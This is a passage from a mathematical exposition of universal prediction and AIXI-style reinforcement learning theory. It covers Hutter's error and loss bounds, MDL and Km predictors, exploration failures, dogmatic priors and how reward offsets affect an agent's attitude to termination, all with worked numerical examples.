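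Let Q be the expected number of steps on which the two predictors make different guesses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the extra errors on these steps total at most √(2QS_n). At least one of two different guesses is wrong, so Q is at most the sum of both predictors' expected errors. Solving for the mixture's errors gives Hutter's bound, where E_ξ and E_μ are the expected errors of the mixture and the informed predictor over the first n symbols:

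E_ξ − E_μ ≤ S_n + √(4E_μS_n + S_n²)

Suppose the informed predictor guesses wrongly on a tenth of the symbols and the source has 100 bits. Over 100,000 symbols, the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors and the mixture makes at most about 1,740 more, or 17 per cent. Over ten million symbols, the informed predictor makes a million errors and the mixture at most about 16,700 more, or 1.7 per cent. The number of extra errors may keep growing, but no faster than roughly the square root of the number of errors that even the informed predictor makes.

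If the true probability always stays at least ε away from one half, the number of extra errors is at most b/ε². Decisions where the probability is close to one half make this number grow. Without such an assumption, the general bound is nearly the best possible. Hutter constructs 2ⁿ sources, each a sequence of slightly biased coin tosses with a different pattern of biases, on which the mixture can reach the general bound exactly. Every other deterministic predictor makes at least half as many extra errors on at least one of these sources.

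Errors are simpler to count when the source is deterministic. Whenever the most-probable-symbol predictor errs, the mixture gave the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability of the observed string falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below w_μ, so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w_μ) errors, which is 100 for a source with a weight of 2^(−100). A single-model predictor can make far more errors, because an error may eliminate only one model. No predictor can improve on the mixture's bound in general. If a class contains 2^100 binary sequences, one for each possible pattern of the first 100 symbols, every deterministic predictor gets all of the first 100 symbols wrong on one of them.

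These counts assume that the forecaster sees each symbol after guessing it. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, describe the case where the forecaster learns only whether the guess was right. If the same unknown symbol recurs forever and there are a million possibilities, this forecaster may have to try nearly all of them, while one who sees the symbol would know it after one step.

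### Losses and profits

The bound for general losses has the same form. Scale the losses to run from 0 to 1, and let L be the total expected loss of the best informed decision maker over n steps. Someone who minimises expected loss under the mixture then loses at most

2D_n + 2√(L D_n)

more than that. For the person who chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses, suppose that the informed choice costs 0.1 a day on average and that the weather has a 100-bit description. Over 10,000 days, L is 1,000 and the excess is at most 665. Over a million days, L is 100,000 and the excess is at most about 5,400, so the average excess per day falls from 0.067 to 0.0054.

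The bound also improves if the true chance of rain never comes within 0.05 of the critical probability of one eighth. A wrong choice then requires a forecast error above 0.05, and its excess loss is at most 16 times the squared error in the chance of rain. Those squared errors sum to at most b/2, so the total excess loss is at most about 555, however many days go by.

Relative entropy cannot be replaced here by the smaller squared error. Hutter's counterexample resembles insurance against a rare event. The event never happens, but a rival model with half of the weight gives it a 2 per cent chance, so the mixture gives it 1 per cent. A false alarm brings a loss of 0.01 and a missed event a loss of 1. A predictor that uses the mixture raises the alarm and loses 0.01. With squared error in place of relative entropy, the same formula would limit the loss to 0.0004.

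For gamblers and investors, Hutter turns the loss bound into a time by which the expected total profit becomes positive. If profits per round lie between p_min and p_max, a range of p_Δ, and the informed player earns p̄ per round on average, the mixture player is in profit once

n > 2p_Δ(2p_max − p̄)/p̄² × D_n

His example uses two dice. One has two black and four white faces, and the other has four black and two white. The dealer picks a die each round by a fixed rule, such as whether the corresponding digit of π is a 7. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 for a correct guess. Someone who knows the rule is right two thirds of the time and earns a third of a dollar per round. The formula then requires 330 × K(μ) ln 2 rounds, which is about 2,300 for a 10-bit rule and about 22,900 for a 100-bit rule.

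The numbers are large because the profit in a single round can vary over a range of $5, 15 times the average profit. Hutter compares this to reading a weak signal through noise, where each bit has to be repeated roughly 15² times. He admits he has no proof that the average profit corresponds to the signal.

The player also needs enough money to keep playing until then. For the 100-bit rule, the same bound allows an expected deficit of up to about $2,100, around round 5,150, so a player who starts with $1,000 has no guarantee of reaching the profitable rounds.

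### A decision time drawn at random

The bound on total error doesn't determine when the bad forecasts occur, and the delayed switches show that they can occur after any fixed waiting time. Chernov and colleagues regard this as a drawback of universality, which rules out useful statements about M's accuracy at particular times.

A decision maker who acts at a random time is an exception. If the time is drawn uniformly from steps 1 to n, independently of the data, the expected squared error at that time is at most b/n. For a 100-bit source and a million symbols, this bound is about 0.00007, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.008.

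*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* includes this random draw in its definition of successful prediction. Its measure of error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any set of next symbols. The error exceeds ε with probability at most δ once the sequence is longer than a constant times s/(ε²δ), where s is the length of the generating program. If we work out the constant, this length is about 347,000 symbols for b = 69.3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

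An auditor who picks days at random can use this guarantee. It doesn't cover days set by a flood, a market crash or an opponent who has studied the predictor, because the forecast may be bad on exactly those days. It also doesn't cover people who bet only when a forecast looks unusually favourable, since their choice of day depends on the forecast. In these cases, only the bound on the expected number of large errors still applies. An opponent who waits for errors above 0.1 will find at most 6,930 of them in expectation, but a single one may be enough for the opponent to succeed.

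### When one error is very costly

If losses run from 0 to C instead of 0 to 1, the bound on excess loss becomes 2CD_n + 2√(C L D_n), with L in the new units. If C is one million and the informed decision maker loses nothing, the bound on total loss for a 100-bit source is about 139 million.

If the decision day is chosen at random, the bound on expected excess loss shrinks only slowly as the sequence gets longer. Hutter also proves that the excess loss at a single step, on the scale from 0 to 1, is at most √(2d_t). On a random day among the first n, the expected excess loss is therefore at most C√(2b/n), which is about 11,800 when n and C are both a million. The bound falls below 1 only after about 1.4 × 10^14 symbols. The dice game has the same problem. If the worst round could cost a million dollars, while the best and average profits stayed the same, the time needed to guarantee a profit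 would rise from 22,900 rounds to about 4.6 billion.

These totals combine two different kinds of mistake. Suppose that taking a daily precaution brings a loss of 1, and that a disaster adds a loss of a million if the precaution was skipped and nothing if it was taken. The decision maker skips the precaution only when M gives a disaster a probability below one in a million. If the source is deterministic with a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), each disaster on an unprotected day multiplies M's probability of the observed string by less than 10^(−6). By dominance, there can be at most five such disasters.

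Needless precautions are much harder to limit, because each one may reduce the probability of the observed string by only a millionth. As many as 69 million can therefore occur, and most of the permitted loss comes from excessive caution. An insurer with a long horizon can tolerate this, but a limit of five disasters doesn't help someone who would not survive the first.

### The choice of universal machine

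All these numbers depend on K(μ), which depends on the universal machine. If running one machine's programs on another takes a 1,000-bit interpreter, a source with a 100-bit description on the first machine may need up to 1,100 bits on the second.

| Guarantee for the same source | 100 bits | 1,100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total squared error | 69.3 | 762 |
| Expected forecasts with an error above 0.1 | 6,930 | 76,200 |
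| Wrong guesses, if the source is deterministic | 100 | 1,100 |
| Rounds until profit in the dice game | 22,900 | 252,000 |

Hutter offers two arguments for the universal weights. First, the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other predictor has an expected loss at least as low in every environment of the class and lower in at least one. This holds for every choice of positive weights, so it can't single out one machine. Second, he proves that, among weightings that a short program can generate, the weights 2^(−K) give the smallest bounds up to an additive constant in ln(1/w_μ). He calls this a bootstrap argument, because it assumes a preference for short programs to justify one. He concedes that the constants between different weightings may be too large.

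The weights determine how much a rival predictor can improve on the universal one in each environment. If the rival's loss is one unit higher in a single environment with weight w, its loss can be at most w/v units lower in another with weight v. Accepting one more unit of loss in a 20-bit environment could therefore reduce loss by up to 2^80 units in a 100-bit one. Pareto-optimality alone gives someone who expects the 100-bit environment no reason to accept the universal weights.

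### Future errors, given the data so far

After any history x, a decision maker cares only about future errors. The derivation can restart from that point, with the true distribution's current weight w_μ(x) in place of its prior weight. The expected total error from then on is at most ln(1/w_μ(x)).

After three 1s in the small example, the weights are 0.0625 for model A, 0.1875 for model B and 0.75 for model C. If C is true, the limit on future error has fallen from 2.12 to 0.29. If A is true, the three 1s were misleading, and the limit has risen from 0.45 to 2.77. Misleading data can therefore weaken the guarantee. The original limit accounted for such data only on average, since they are improbable under the true distribution.

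Chernov and colleagues prove two limits of this kind for M. After l symbols, the future error is at most

( K(μ | x) + K(l) ) ln 2

up to an additive constant. K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it has the past data as input. If the history reveals the source, this term almost vanishes. In their example, every symbol is the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours. A typical picture of this size takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's original bound permits millions of errors. After one picture, the new bound permits only a constant number.

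The term K(l) arises because M gives extra probability to changes at easily described times, and Chernov and colleagues show that the term can't be removed in general. For typical history lengths l, K(l) grows like the logarithm of l, so this bound on future error can rise even as the forecaster gets more data.

Their second limit replaces K(l) with a term that depends on how untypical the data are. This is measured by the randomness deficiency of x, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), which is large when other models in M give the data a much higher probability than the true distribution μ does. The bound includes only the complexity of the rounded-up deficiency. The other term becomes a form of K(μ | x) that never increases as the history grows. On a random sequence, this second limit does not grow with l. Suppose a pattern of n zeros followed by a 1 repeats forever, where n is a typical number near a million.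 After the first repetition, the earlier limit contains K(n), which is about 29 bits in the code used for the delayed switches. The second limit contains only the complexity of a number near 29, which takes 9 bits. Both figures omit constants.

A user cannot compute either bound for the actual source, because K and M are incomputable and the formulas contain the unknown μ. The user can assume a particular source, use the length of a program for it as an upper estimate of its complexity, and conclude that future error is small if that source is the true one, but the data cannot confirm that it is. Because the bounds have additive constants, they also never become small enough to guarantee an accurate forecast at the next step.

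With a finite class of computable models, the user can calculate the weights directly. After ten 1s in the small example, model C has a weight of about 0.998. If C is true, the total future error is at most 0.002, so every later forecast of a 1 is within about 0.03 of the truth. This guarantee covers each remaining step, but it depends on C being the source. A fair coin would produce the same ten symbols about once in a thousand runs, and the forecaster would then be confidently wrong on the next toss.

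## Predictors that commit to a single model

A forecaster that uses a mixture has to run every model in the class at every step. Most practical methods instead search for one good model and forecast with it alone. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give the example of training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting. The chosen model's forecasts often still converge to the true probabilities, but the bound on their total error can be exponentially larger than the mixture's bound of ln(1/w_μ). The forecaster also loses the small probabilities that the rejected models would have contributed.

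### Choosing by code length, by shortest program or by lot

The minimum description length rule, or MDL, chooses the model that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. One part describes the model and takes log₂(1/w_ν) bits. The other describes the data with the help of the model and takes log₂(1/ν(x)) bits. The total is shortest for the model with the largest product w_ν ν(x), which is also the model with the highest posterior weight. In the small example with three models, the lengths are as follows:

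| Model | Bits for the model | Total after one 1 | Total after two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly 0s | 0.64 | 2.64 | 4.64 |
| B, fair coin | 2.06 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| C, only 1s | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The rule selects model A after one 1 and model C after two. Under model C a 0 is impossible, but the mixture still gives it a 27 per cent chance.

Poland and Hutter call this procedure static MDL. Their alternative, dynamic MDL, finds the best description of the history together with each possible next symbol. After two 1s, the largest product is 0.12 if a 1 follows and 0.03 if a 0 follows. Scaling these numbers to sum to 1 gives a 20 per cent chance that the next symbol is 0. Dynamic MDL therefore keeps some of the mixture's caution, but it needs a separate search for each possible symbol.

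Another rule, the Km predictor, uses the monotone complexity Km(x), which is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. It keeps only the largest of the terms 2^(−length) that add up to M(x), which is 2^(−Km(x)). Its forecast for the symbol a is 2^(−Km(xa)) divided by 2^(−Km(x)), so a symbol that makes the shortest program three bits longer gets a probability of one eighth.

A forecaster can also pick a model at random at each step, choosing each with probability equal to its posterior weight. After two 1s, it picks model C about 55 per cent of the time.

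### One error for each wrong model

Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected squared error is at most 1/w_μ + ln(1/w_μ) for normalised dynamic MDL and at most 21/w_μ for static MDL. If the true distribution has a prior weight of 2^(−20), these bounds are about one million and 22 million, while the mixture's bound is about 14. For a source with a 100-bit description, both MDL bounds exceed 10^30, and the mixture's is 69.

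The term 1/w_μ comes from the normalisation. Let ϱ(x) be the largest product w_ν ν(x). Dynamic MDL can use a different model for each continuation of x, so the continuations' values of ϱ can add up to more than ϱ(x). In the small example, they add up to 0.15 after two 1s, when ϱ(x) is 0.12. Normalising removes this excess but lowers the forecast for the symbol that occurs. The expected loss from normalising at x is at most the excess times μ(x)/ϱ(x), a ratio that never exceeds 1/w_μ. If all the models are measures, the excesses over all strings add up to at most 1, because the sums for successive steps telescope. The total expected loss from normalising is therefore at most 1/w_μ.

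Poland and Hutter show with an example that the limit cannot be much lower in general. Their class contains N equally weighted models of a binary sequence. The true model produces only 1s. The others are numbered from 1 to N − 1, and model i produces 1s until step i and only 0s from then on. Each 1 therefore refutes exactly one wrong model.

Suppose static MDL breaks ties in favour of the model that switches earliest. At step 1 it selects model 1 and predicts a 0. When a 1 appears, it selects model 2 and again predicts a 0. This repeats until it has been wrong N − 1 times in a row. Both continuations have equally good descriptions at each of these steps, so dynamic MDL gives each a probability of one half. The mixture does much better. At step t, N − t + 1 models remain and only one predicts a 0, so the mixture gives a 0 a probability of 1/(N − t + 1). This is less than one in a million at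 the start and never exceeds one half during these steps.

With N = 2^20, so that the true model has a weight of 2^(−20), the totals over the whole sequence are:

| Forecaster | Probability given to wrong symbols | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| Random selection (expected) | 13.4 | 26.9 |
| Dynamic MDL | 524,000 | 524,000 |
| Static MDL, earliest switch first | 1,049,000 | 2,097,000 |

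If a 1 stands for a flood, static MDL predicts every morning that the floods have just ended. Someone who acts on this forecast skips the precautions and suffers about a million floods unprotected. The mixture always gives a flood a probability of at least one half, so its user takes precautions every time. Static MDL therefore has no counterpart to the mixture's limit of five unprotected disasters. It would make no errors here if it broke ties in favor of the model that produces only 1s, but the forecaster can't know in advance which way of breaking ties will turn out to be right.

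The gap remains for decisions with general losses. If losses range from 0 to 1 per step and an informed decision maker loses nothing, Poland and Hutter's bound on the total loss of a static MDL user is 42/w_μ. For a weight of 2^(−20), this is about 44 million, compared with 28 for the mixture. Since nobody can lose more than 1 per step, the bound adds no constraint on losses over the first 44 million decisions.

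Forecasting further ahead makes the problem worse. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) considers deterministic models and forecasts of the next h symbols. The selected model may be wrong only about the last of these symbols, so h successive forecasts can fail before the data refute it. If the true model is number m in the order of selection, the number of wrong forecasts can reach h(m − 1). The mixture's bound also grows in proportion to h, but h multiplies the logarithm of 1/w_μ instead of m − 1.

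### Large totals that do little harm

A predictor can have a large total error even if its forecasts soon become accurate. Poland and Hutter also consider a fair coin in a class with N biased coins, whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, ever closer to one half. With equal weights, static MDL has a total squared error of at least (N − 4)/84, or about 12,500 for N = 2^20. But the squared error at step n falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so after 10,000 tosses a typical forecast is off by roughly 0.01. The total becomes large only because these small errors continue for an astronomically long time.

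Poland and Hutter call this pattern tolerable and the long run of errors in the previous example critical. They suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of how fast MDL converges. For someone who has to decide at time t, they are right, because the tolerable pattern gives a useful forecast at most late times, while the critical pattern gives none for a million steps. They cite proofs that only the tolerable pattern occurs when the symbols are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the prior weights fall off fast enough. When they wrote, it was an open question whether similar results hold for more general sources.

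MDL forecasts can converge even when MDL never settles on one model. Poland and Hutter construct two models whose posterior weights keep overtaking each other, so MDL switches between them forever. The two models' forecasts grow ever more alike, so the switching does not harm prediction. MDL can also settle on a wrong model whose forecasts approach the true ones. Hutter proves that, for any countable class of measures that contains the true one, the selected model's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. As with the mixture, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

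All these results require the true distribution to be in the class. Poland and Hutter warn that MDL can fail dramatically without this assumption.

### The shortest program and rare events

Hutter's *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005) examines the Km predictor. For a deterministic computable sequence, it gives the symbol that occurs a probability of exactly 1 at all but at most Km steps, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. M does not have this property. The Km predictor's forecasts for symbols that do not occur converge to zero, but Hutter's explicit bound on their sum is 2^Km. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, this bound would allow a forecast of 1 for the wrong symbol at each of the first 2^500 steps.

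Km forecasts need not sum to 1, so the forecasts for both symbols can be 1 at the same time. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this happens. One 64-bit program prints 0s forever, and nearly every other 64-bit program prints some number of 0s and then switches to 1s. After almost any number of 0s up to 2^64, the shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 are both 64 bits long. The Km predictor therefore assigns probability 1 to the symbol 1 at 2^64 − 2 steps of a sequence that contains only 0s. On the same machine, the probabilities that M assigns to the symbol 1 over these steps sum to about 44, because M also depends on how many programs produce each continuation.

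This matters when deciding whether to insure against a rare and damaging event. On every day without a disaster, the Km predictor may forecast the symbol that occurs, "no disaster", perfectly. But the decision to insure depends on its forecast for "disaster", the symbol that has not occurred. With the earlier losses of 1 for a precaution and a million for a disaster, a user of Km on Hutter's machine would insure on all 2^64 − 2 days. Normalising the forecasts would lower the predicted chance of disaster only to one half, still far above the critical level of one in a million. M's forecast, if we count only the 64-bit programs, exceeds that level only on about the last million of those days.

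Hutter also gives a bound for Km that grows only as the cube of the program's length, but its constant depends on the machine and can be as large as 2^64 in cases like this one. He leaves open whether some natural machine has a constant of reasonable size.

If the source is probabilistic, the Km predictor may never converge. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so its forecasts can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the true chance of a 1 is always 3/8, every forecast is off by at least 1/8. Normalised forecasts for two symbols can take values such as 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, but none between 1/3 and 1/2, so if the true chance is always 5/12, every forecast is off by at least 1/12.

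The gaps between possible forecasts can also lead to permanent excess losses. In another of Hutter's examples, the true chance of a 1 is 0.4 and a person has three options:

| Option | Loss if 0 | Loss if 1 | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Hedge | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Bet on 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.400 |

Hedging is best if the chance of a 1 lies between 3/8 and 7/16. The normalised Km forecast never falls in this range, so its user never hedges and loses 0.025 more than necessary at every step, or 25,000 over a million steps. The mixture's excess loss per step tends to zero in the same situation.

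The failure is surprising because 2^(−Km(x)) stays within a constant factor of M(x) on almost every sequence from a computable source. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so if one of them is too small by a factor of two, the forecast doubles or halves. Hutter notes that Li and Vitányi, in their textbook, wrongly concluded from this closeness that choosing the symbol with the shortest description eventually amounts to choosing the most probable one. He doesn't claim that Km fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he thinks modest extra assumptions may be enough to prove good performance.

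A simpler rule finds the shortest program that prints the data so far and predicts whatever that program prints next. Its forecasts are always 0 or 1, so they can't converge to any probability in between.

### Drawing a model at random

Random selection avoids the long run of errors in the example with N models. At each step, its chance of drawing the one model that is about to fail equals the mixture's probability of a 0, so it makes an expected 13.4 wrong predictions. In general, its forecast averaged over the draws equals the mixture's, but the forecast from a single draw can be far from that average. After two 1s in the small example, the drawn model gives a 0 a probability of 75, 50 or 0 per cent, and someone who fears a 0 is unprotected whenever model C is drawn.

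Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, report a bound on the total error of random selection that depends on ln(1/w_μ) and on the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread over the models. For 2^20 equally weighted models, the bound is a few hundred times a constant, much closer to the mixture's bound than to MDL's.

For the universal class, the entropy is infinite because there are so many long programs, so this bound is infinite too. For every finite string, the class contains a model that prints the string and then tosses coins. The weights of these models have a finite sum, but their average description length is infinite. Poland and Zeugmann restore a finite bound by dividing the weight of each program of length l by l². This divides the weight of a 100-bit program by 10,000, which is equivalent to making the program about 13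 bits longer.

### Why people choose one model anyway

The usual reason to commit to a single model is to save computation, since static MDL needs only one search at each step. Poland and Zeugmann consider the MDL bound irrelevant in practice for all but very small classes, and recommend choosing the prior weights carefully to obtain better bounds. The saving disappears in the universal class, where no version of MDL is computable. A program can approximate the dynamic forecasts there, but it is unclear whether any program can approximate the static ones.

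A single model is also easier to inspect. An engineer can read its assumptions, test them separately and reject the model if one is absurd, which is hardly possible with an average over a million models. This advantage is smaller if the selected model keeps changing, or if it is wrong but happens to predict well.

With a small class, the forecaster can check how much it matters to use the selected model instead of the mixture. If the selected model has a fraction p of the posterior weight, its forecast for any symbol differs from the mixture's by at most 1 − p. For model C after ten 1s, the difference is at most 0.002, which is negligible for the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. But if a 0 is the disaster with a loss of a million, the mixture still gives it a probability of about 0.001, a thousand times the level at which the precaution is worth taking. Someone who relies on model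 C alone will not take the precaution.

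## Theorems about agents whose actions change what they observe

The bounds on total error and total loss assume that the agent's decisions do not affect the sequence it predicts. For example, someone who chooses sunglasses over an umbrella still sees whether it rains, and can then work out the loss from either choice. But an agent that never opens the door of its room never observes what would happen if it did, and its forecasts about actions it never takes may stay wrong forever.

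### AIXI and what it learns

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after every history and action. The value of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, with less weight on later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next reward has a weight of 0.1, the one after it 0.09, and so on. These weights sum to 1, so a policy that always receives a reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

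AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the universal mixture, with the same prior weights 2^(−K(ν)), over environments that respond to actions. If w_ν(h) is the weight of the environment ν after the history h, the mixture value of a policy π is

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) V_ν^π(h)

where V_ν^π(h) is the value of π in ν. AIXI follows the policy with the highest mixture value. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the calculation already includes what the agent would learn from each action and how it would use the knowledge.

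*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that, for any fixed policy π, a mixture's value estimate V_ξ^π converges to the true value V_μ^π with probability 1 while the agent follows π. The policy and the true environment μ together generate a random sequence of actions and percepts. The mixture dominates this sequence's distribution with the usual factor w_μ, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy. Another policy may be worth far more, but if AIXI underrates that policy, it won't follow it and won't discover its true value.

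The passive loss bound also compares two decision makers who face the same sequence. In the active setting, an informed agent would have acted differently and seen a different history, so this comparison cannot be made.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI comes to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 with a construction that Leike restates. One action gives a reward of 0.5, and the other leads into a corridor where every reward is 0. The corridor gets longer over time, so entering it at time t has a value of at most 1/t.

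Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Its estimates at those moments would converge to the true values, which tend to zero. But this environment is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. AIXI therefore estimates that staying out is worth at least w/2, and it won't enter once it expects less than that from entering. So it stops entering after some time t₀. Another computable environment behaves identically until t₀ and then gives a reward of 1 for the neglected action at every step. AIXI never discovers this, and it loses 0.5 per step from then on.

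An agent can still be right to stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of 0.5 and a second action yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never yielding a reward, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action once at step 0 has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe action. If the agent tests it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will ever yield one is 1/103. Another test then has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the second action again.

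A single further test is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 1 in 11, or 1 in 101 with a discount factor of 0.99. A more patient agent searches longer but still stops eventually. If the payments start at step 150, the agent forgoes half a unit per step forever, even though it had correctly judged the probability of any such late start to be below one per cent.

### A prior that experience never corrects

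That judgement was correct because the prior was sensible. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how much harm a bad prior can do. They start with any computable deterministic policy, however poor. For every environment, they construct a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then give the copies 99 per cent of the total weight and leave one per cent for the originals. Every lower semicomputable environment still has a positive weight, so the mixture is still universal.

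While the agent obeys the policy, each environment and its copy predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight from one to the other. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing with 99 per cent probability and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In one of Leike's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. The agent follows the policy and earns an average of 1/3 per step, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average.

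On the universal machine that produces this prior, every ordinary program is at most seven bits longer than before. The extra length raises the bound on a passive predictor's total squared error by less than 5, and the error still converges to zero, but the same change can keep an agent on a bad policy for its whole life.

Pareto-optimality is another argument for mixtures in the passive theory, but Leike proves that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose differently after some history. A program can replay that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent makes A's choice and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

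Leike thinks the machines that produce dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, but he points out that excluding them by requiring short translations to and from a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that simple machines produce one. But it does rule out the usual reply that enough data will correct a bad prior.

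### What an agent infers from its own survival

AIXI's mixture consists of semimeasures, so its probabilities for the next percept may sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies at this step, since an agent that receives no further percept never acts again. The paper proves that an agent that maximises value treats the shortfall exactly like the probability of moving into a state where reward is zero forever.

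The zero point of the reward scale then affects behaviour. If being alive gives a reward of 0.5 per step and death gives 0, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, being alive gives −0.5 while death still gives 0, so the same agent seeks death. Without a gap, this shift would not change any decision.

Martin and colleagues also find that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of its chance of death tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. To see why, suppose an agent starts with equal weights on two models, one giving a 10 per cent chance of death at every step and the other giving none. Each step the agent survives multiplies the first model's weight by 0.9 before rescaling. The estimated chance of death at the next step falls from 5 per cent at the start to 1.1 per cent after 20 steps and 0.05 per cent after 50, even if the first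 model is true and the actual chance stays at 10 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because under the first model the agent has no chance of surviving forever, and only about one agent in 200 survives 50 steps. The survivor's estimate is even reasonable if the two models were in fact equally likely at first. But an agent that bases its precautions on this estimate will drop them while the danger is unchanged. The estimate also falls only for actions the agent takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI continues to expect death from actions it doesn't take.

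Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that a semimeasure's missing probability matches a real chance of death, and suggest reading it as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents the set of all probability distributions that can be formed by dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. An agent can value each policy by its worst expected result over this set, which is called the Choquet integral.

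Their example has two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a gap of one half and the payment comes only if the interaction continues. Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values under the death reading and note that the worst-case value of action 2 is higher. Working out the other values gives:

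| Treatment of the gap | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers action 1 under the first treatment and action 2 under the other two. The worst case is mild here because the lowest possible reward is 1. If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the first two treatments agree. They differ again when rewards run from −1 to 0. Under the death reading, the agent can escape negative rewards through the gap, while the worst case assigns the gap a reward of −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it.

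Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Someone who relies on such an agent is also relying on a choice about how to treat the gap, which the data don't settle. That choice can reverse a decision even when all the probabilities are the same.

### Optimality measured from the current history

AIXI can settle on a suboptimal policy, so researchers looked for agents that never do. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the agent's value at each time with V*, the highest value that any policy can attain from the current history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the gap's average over time must tend to zero, so it may make serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

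Even these demands are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with computable discount weights is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their proof starts with an environment where one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0. To be strongly asymptotically optimal there, the agent must eventually stop choosing the second action for long stretches, because each stretch lowers its value by a fixed share. Another environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough stretch of the second action leads to a reward of 1 per step. The agent never completes such a stretch, so its value stays at least a quarter below the optimum.

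No computable agent can achieve the weak version. A program can simulate the agent and give a reward of 1 only for an action that the agent does not choose, much as Putnam's sequence defeats any computable predictor. For some discount weights, even an incomputable agent fails. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, each adequate period of exploration takes up a fixed share of its life so far, so its average loss does not converge to zero.

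Leike points out that these proofs cover only deterministic agents. A randomised agent can explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so it loses less and less expected value by exploring. Cohen and colleagues cite an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more and achieves even the strong version under ordinary discounting.

The example of the room with one door shows a defect in the definition. The table lists four agents after 1,000 steps. Two stayed in the room, where the reward is 0.5 per step. The other two went through the door at the first step, into either the garden (1 per step) or the cell (0 per step).

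| Behind the door | Agent's choice | Best value from here | Agent's value | Gap now | Reward lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Stayed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell | Went through | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Garden | Stayed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Garden | Went through | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the cell counts as optimal because no policy could do better from where it is. The criterion ignores the disaster once it has happened. The agent that stays in the room when the garden is real counts as a failure, although it has lost the same amount and could still put things right. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and suspect it is unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

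The criterion also requires the agent to take the risk. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds must be certain to open the door if the garden is behind it. The two worlds look identical from inside the room, so the agent is also certain to open the door if the cell is behind it.

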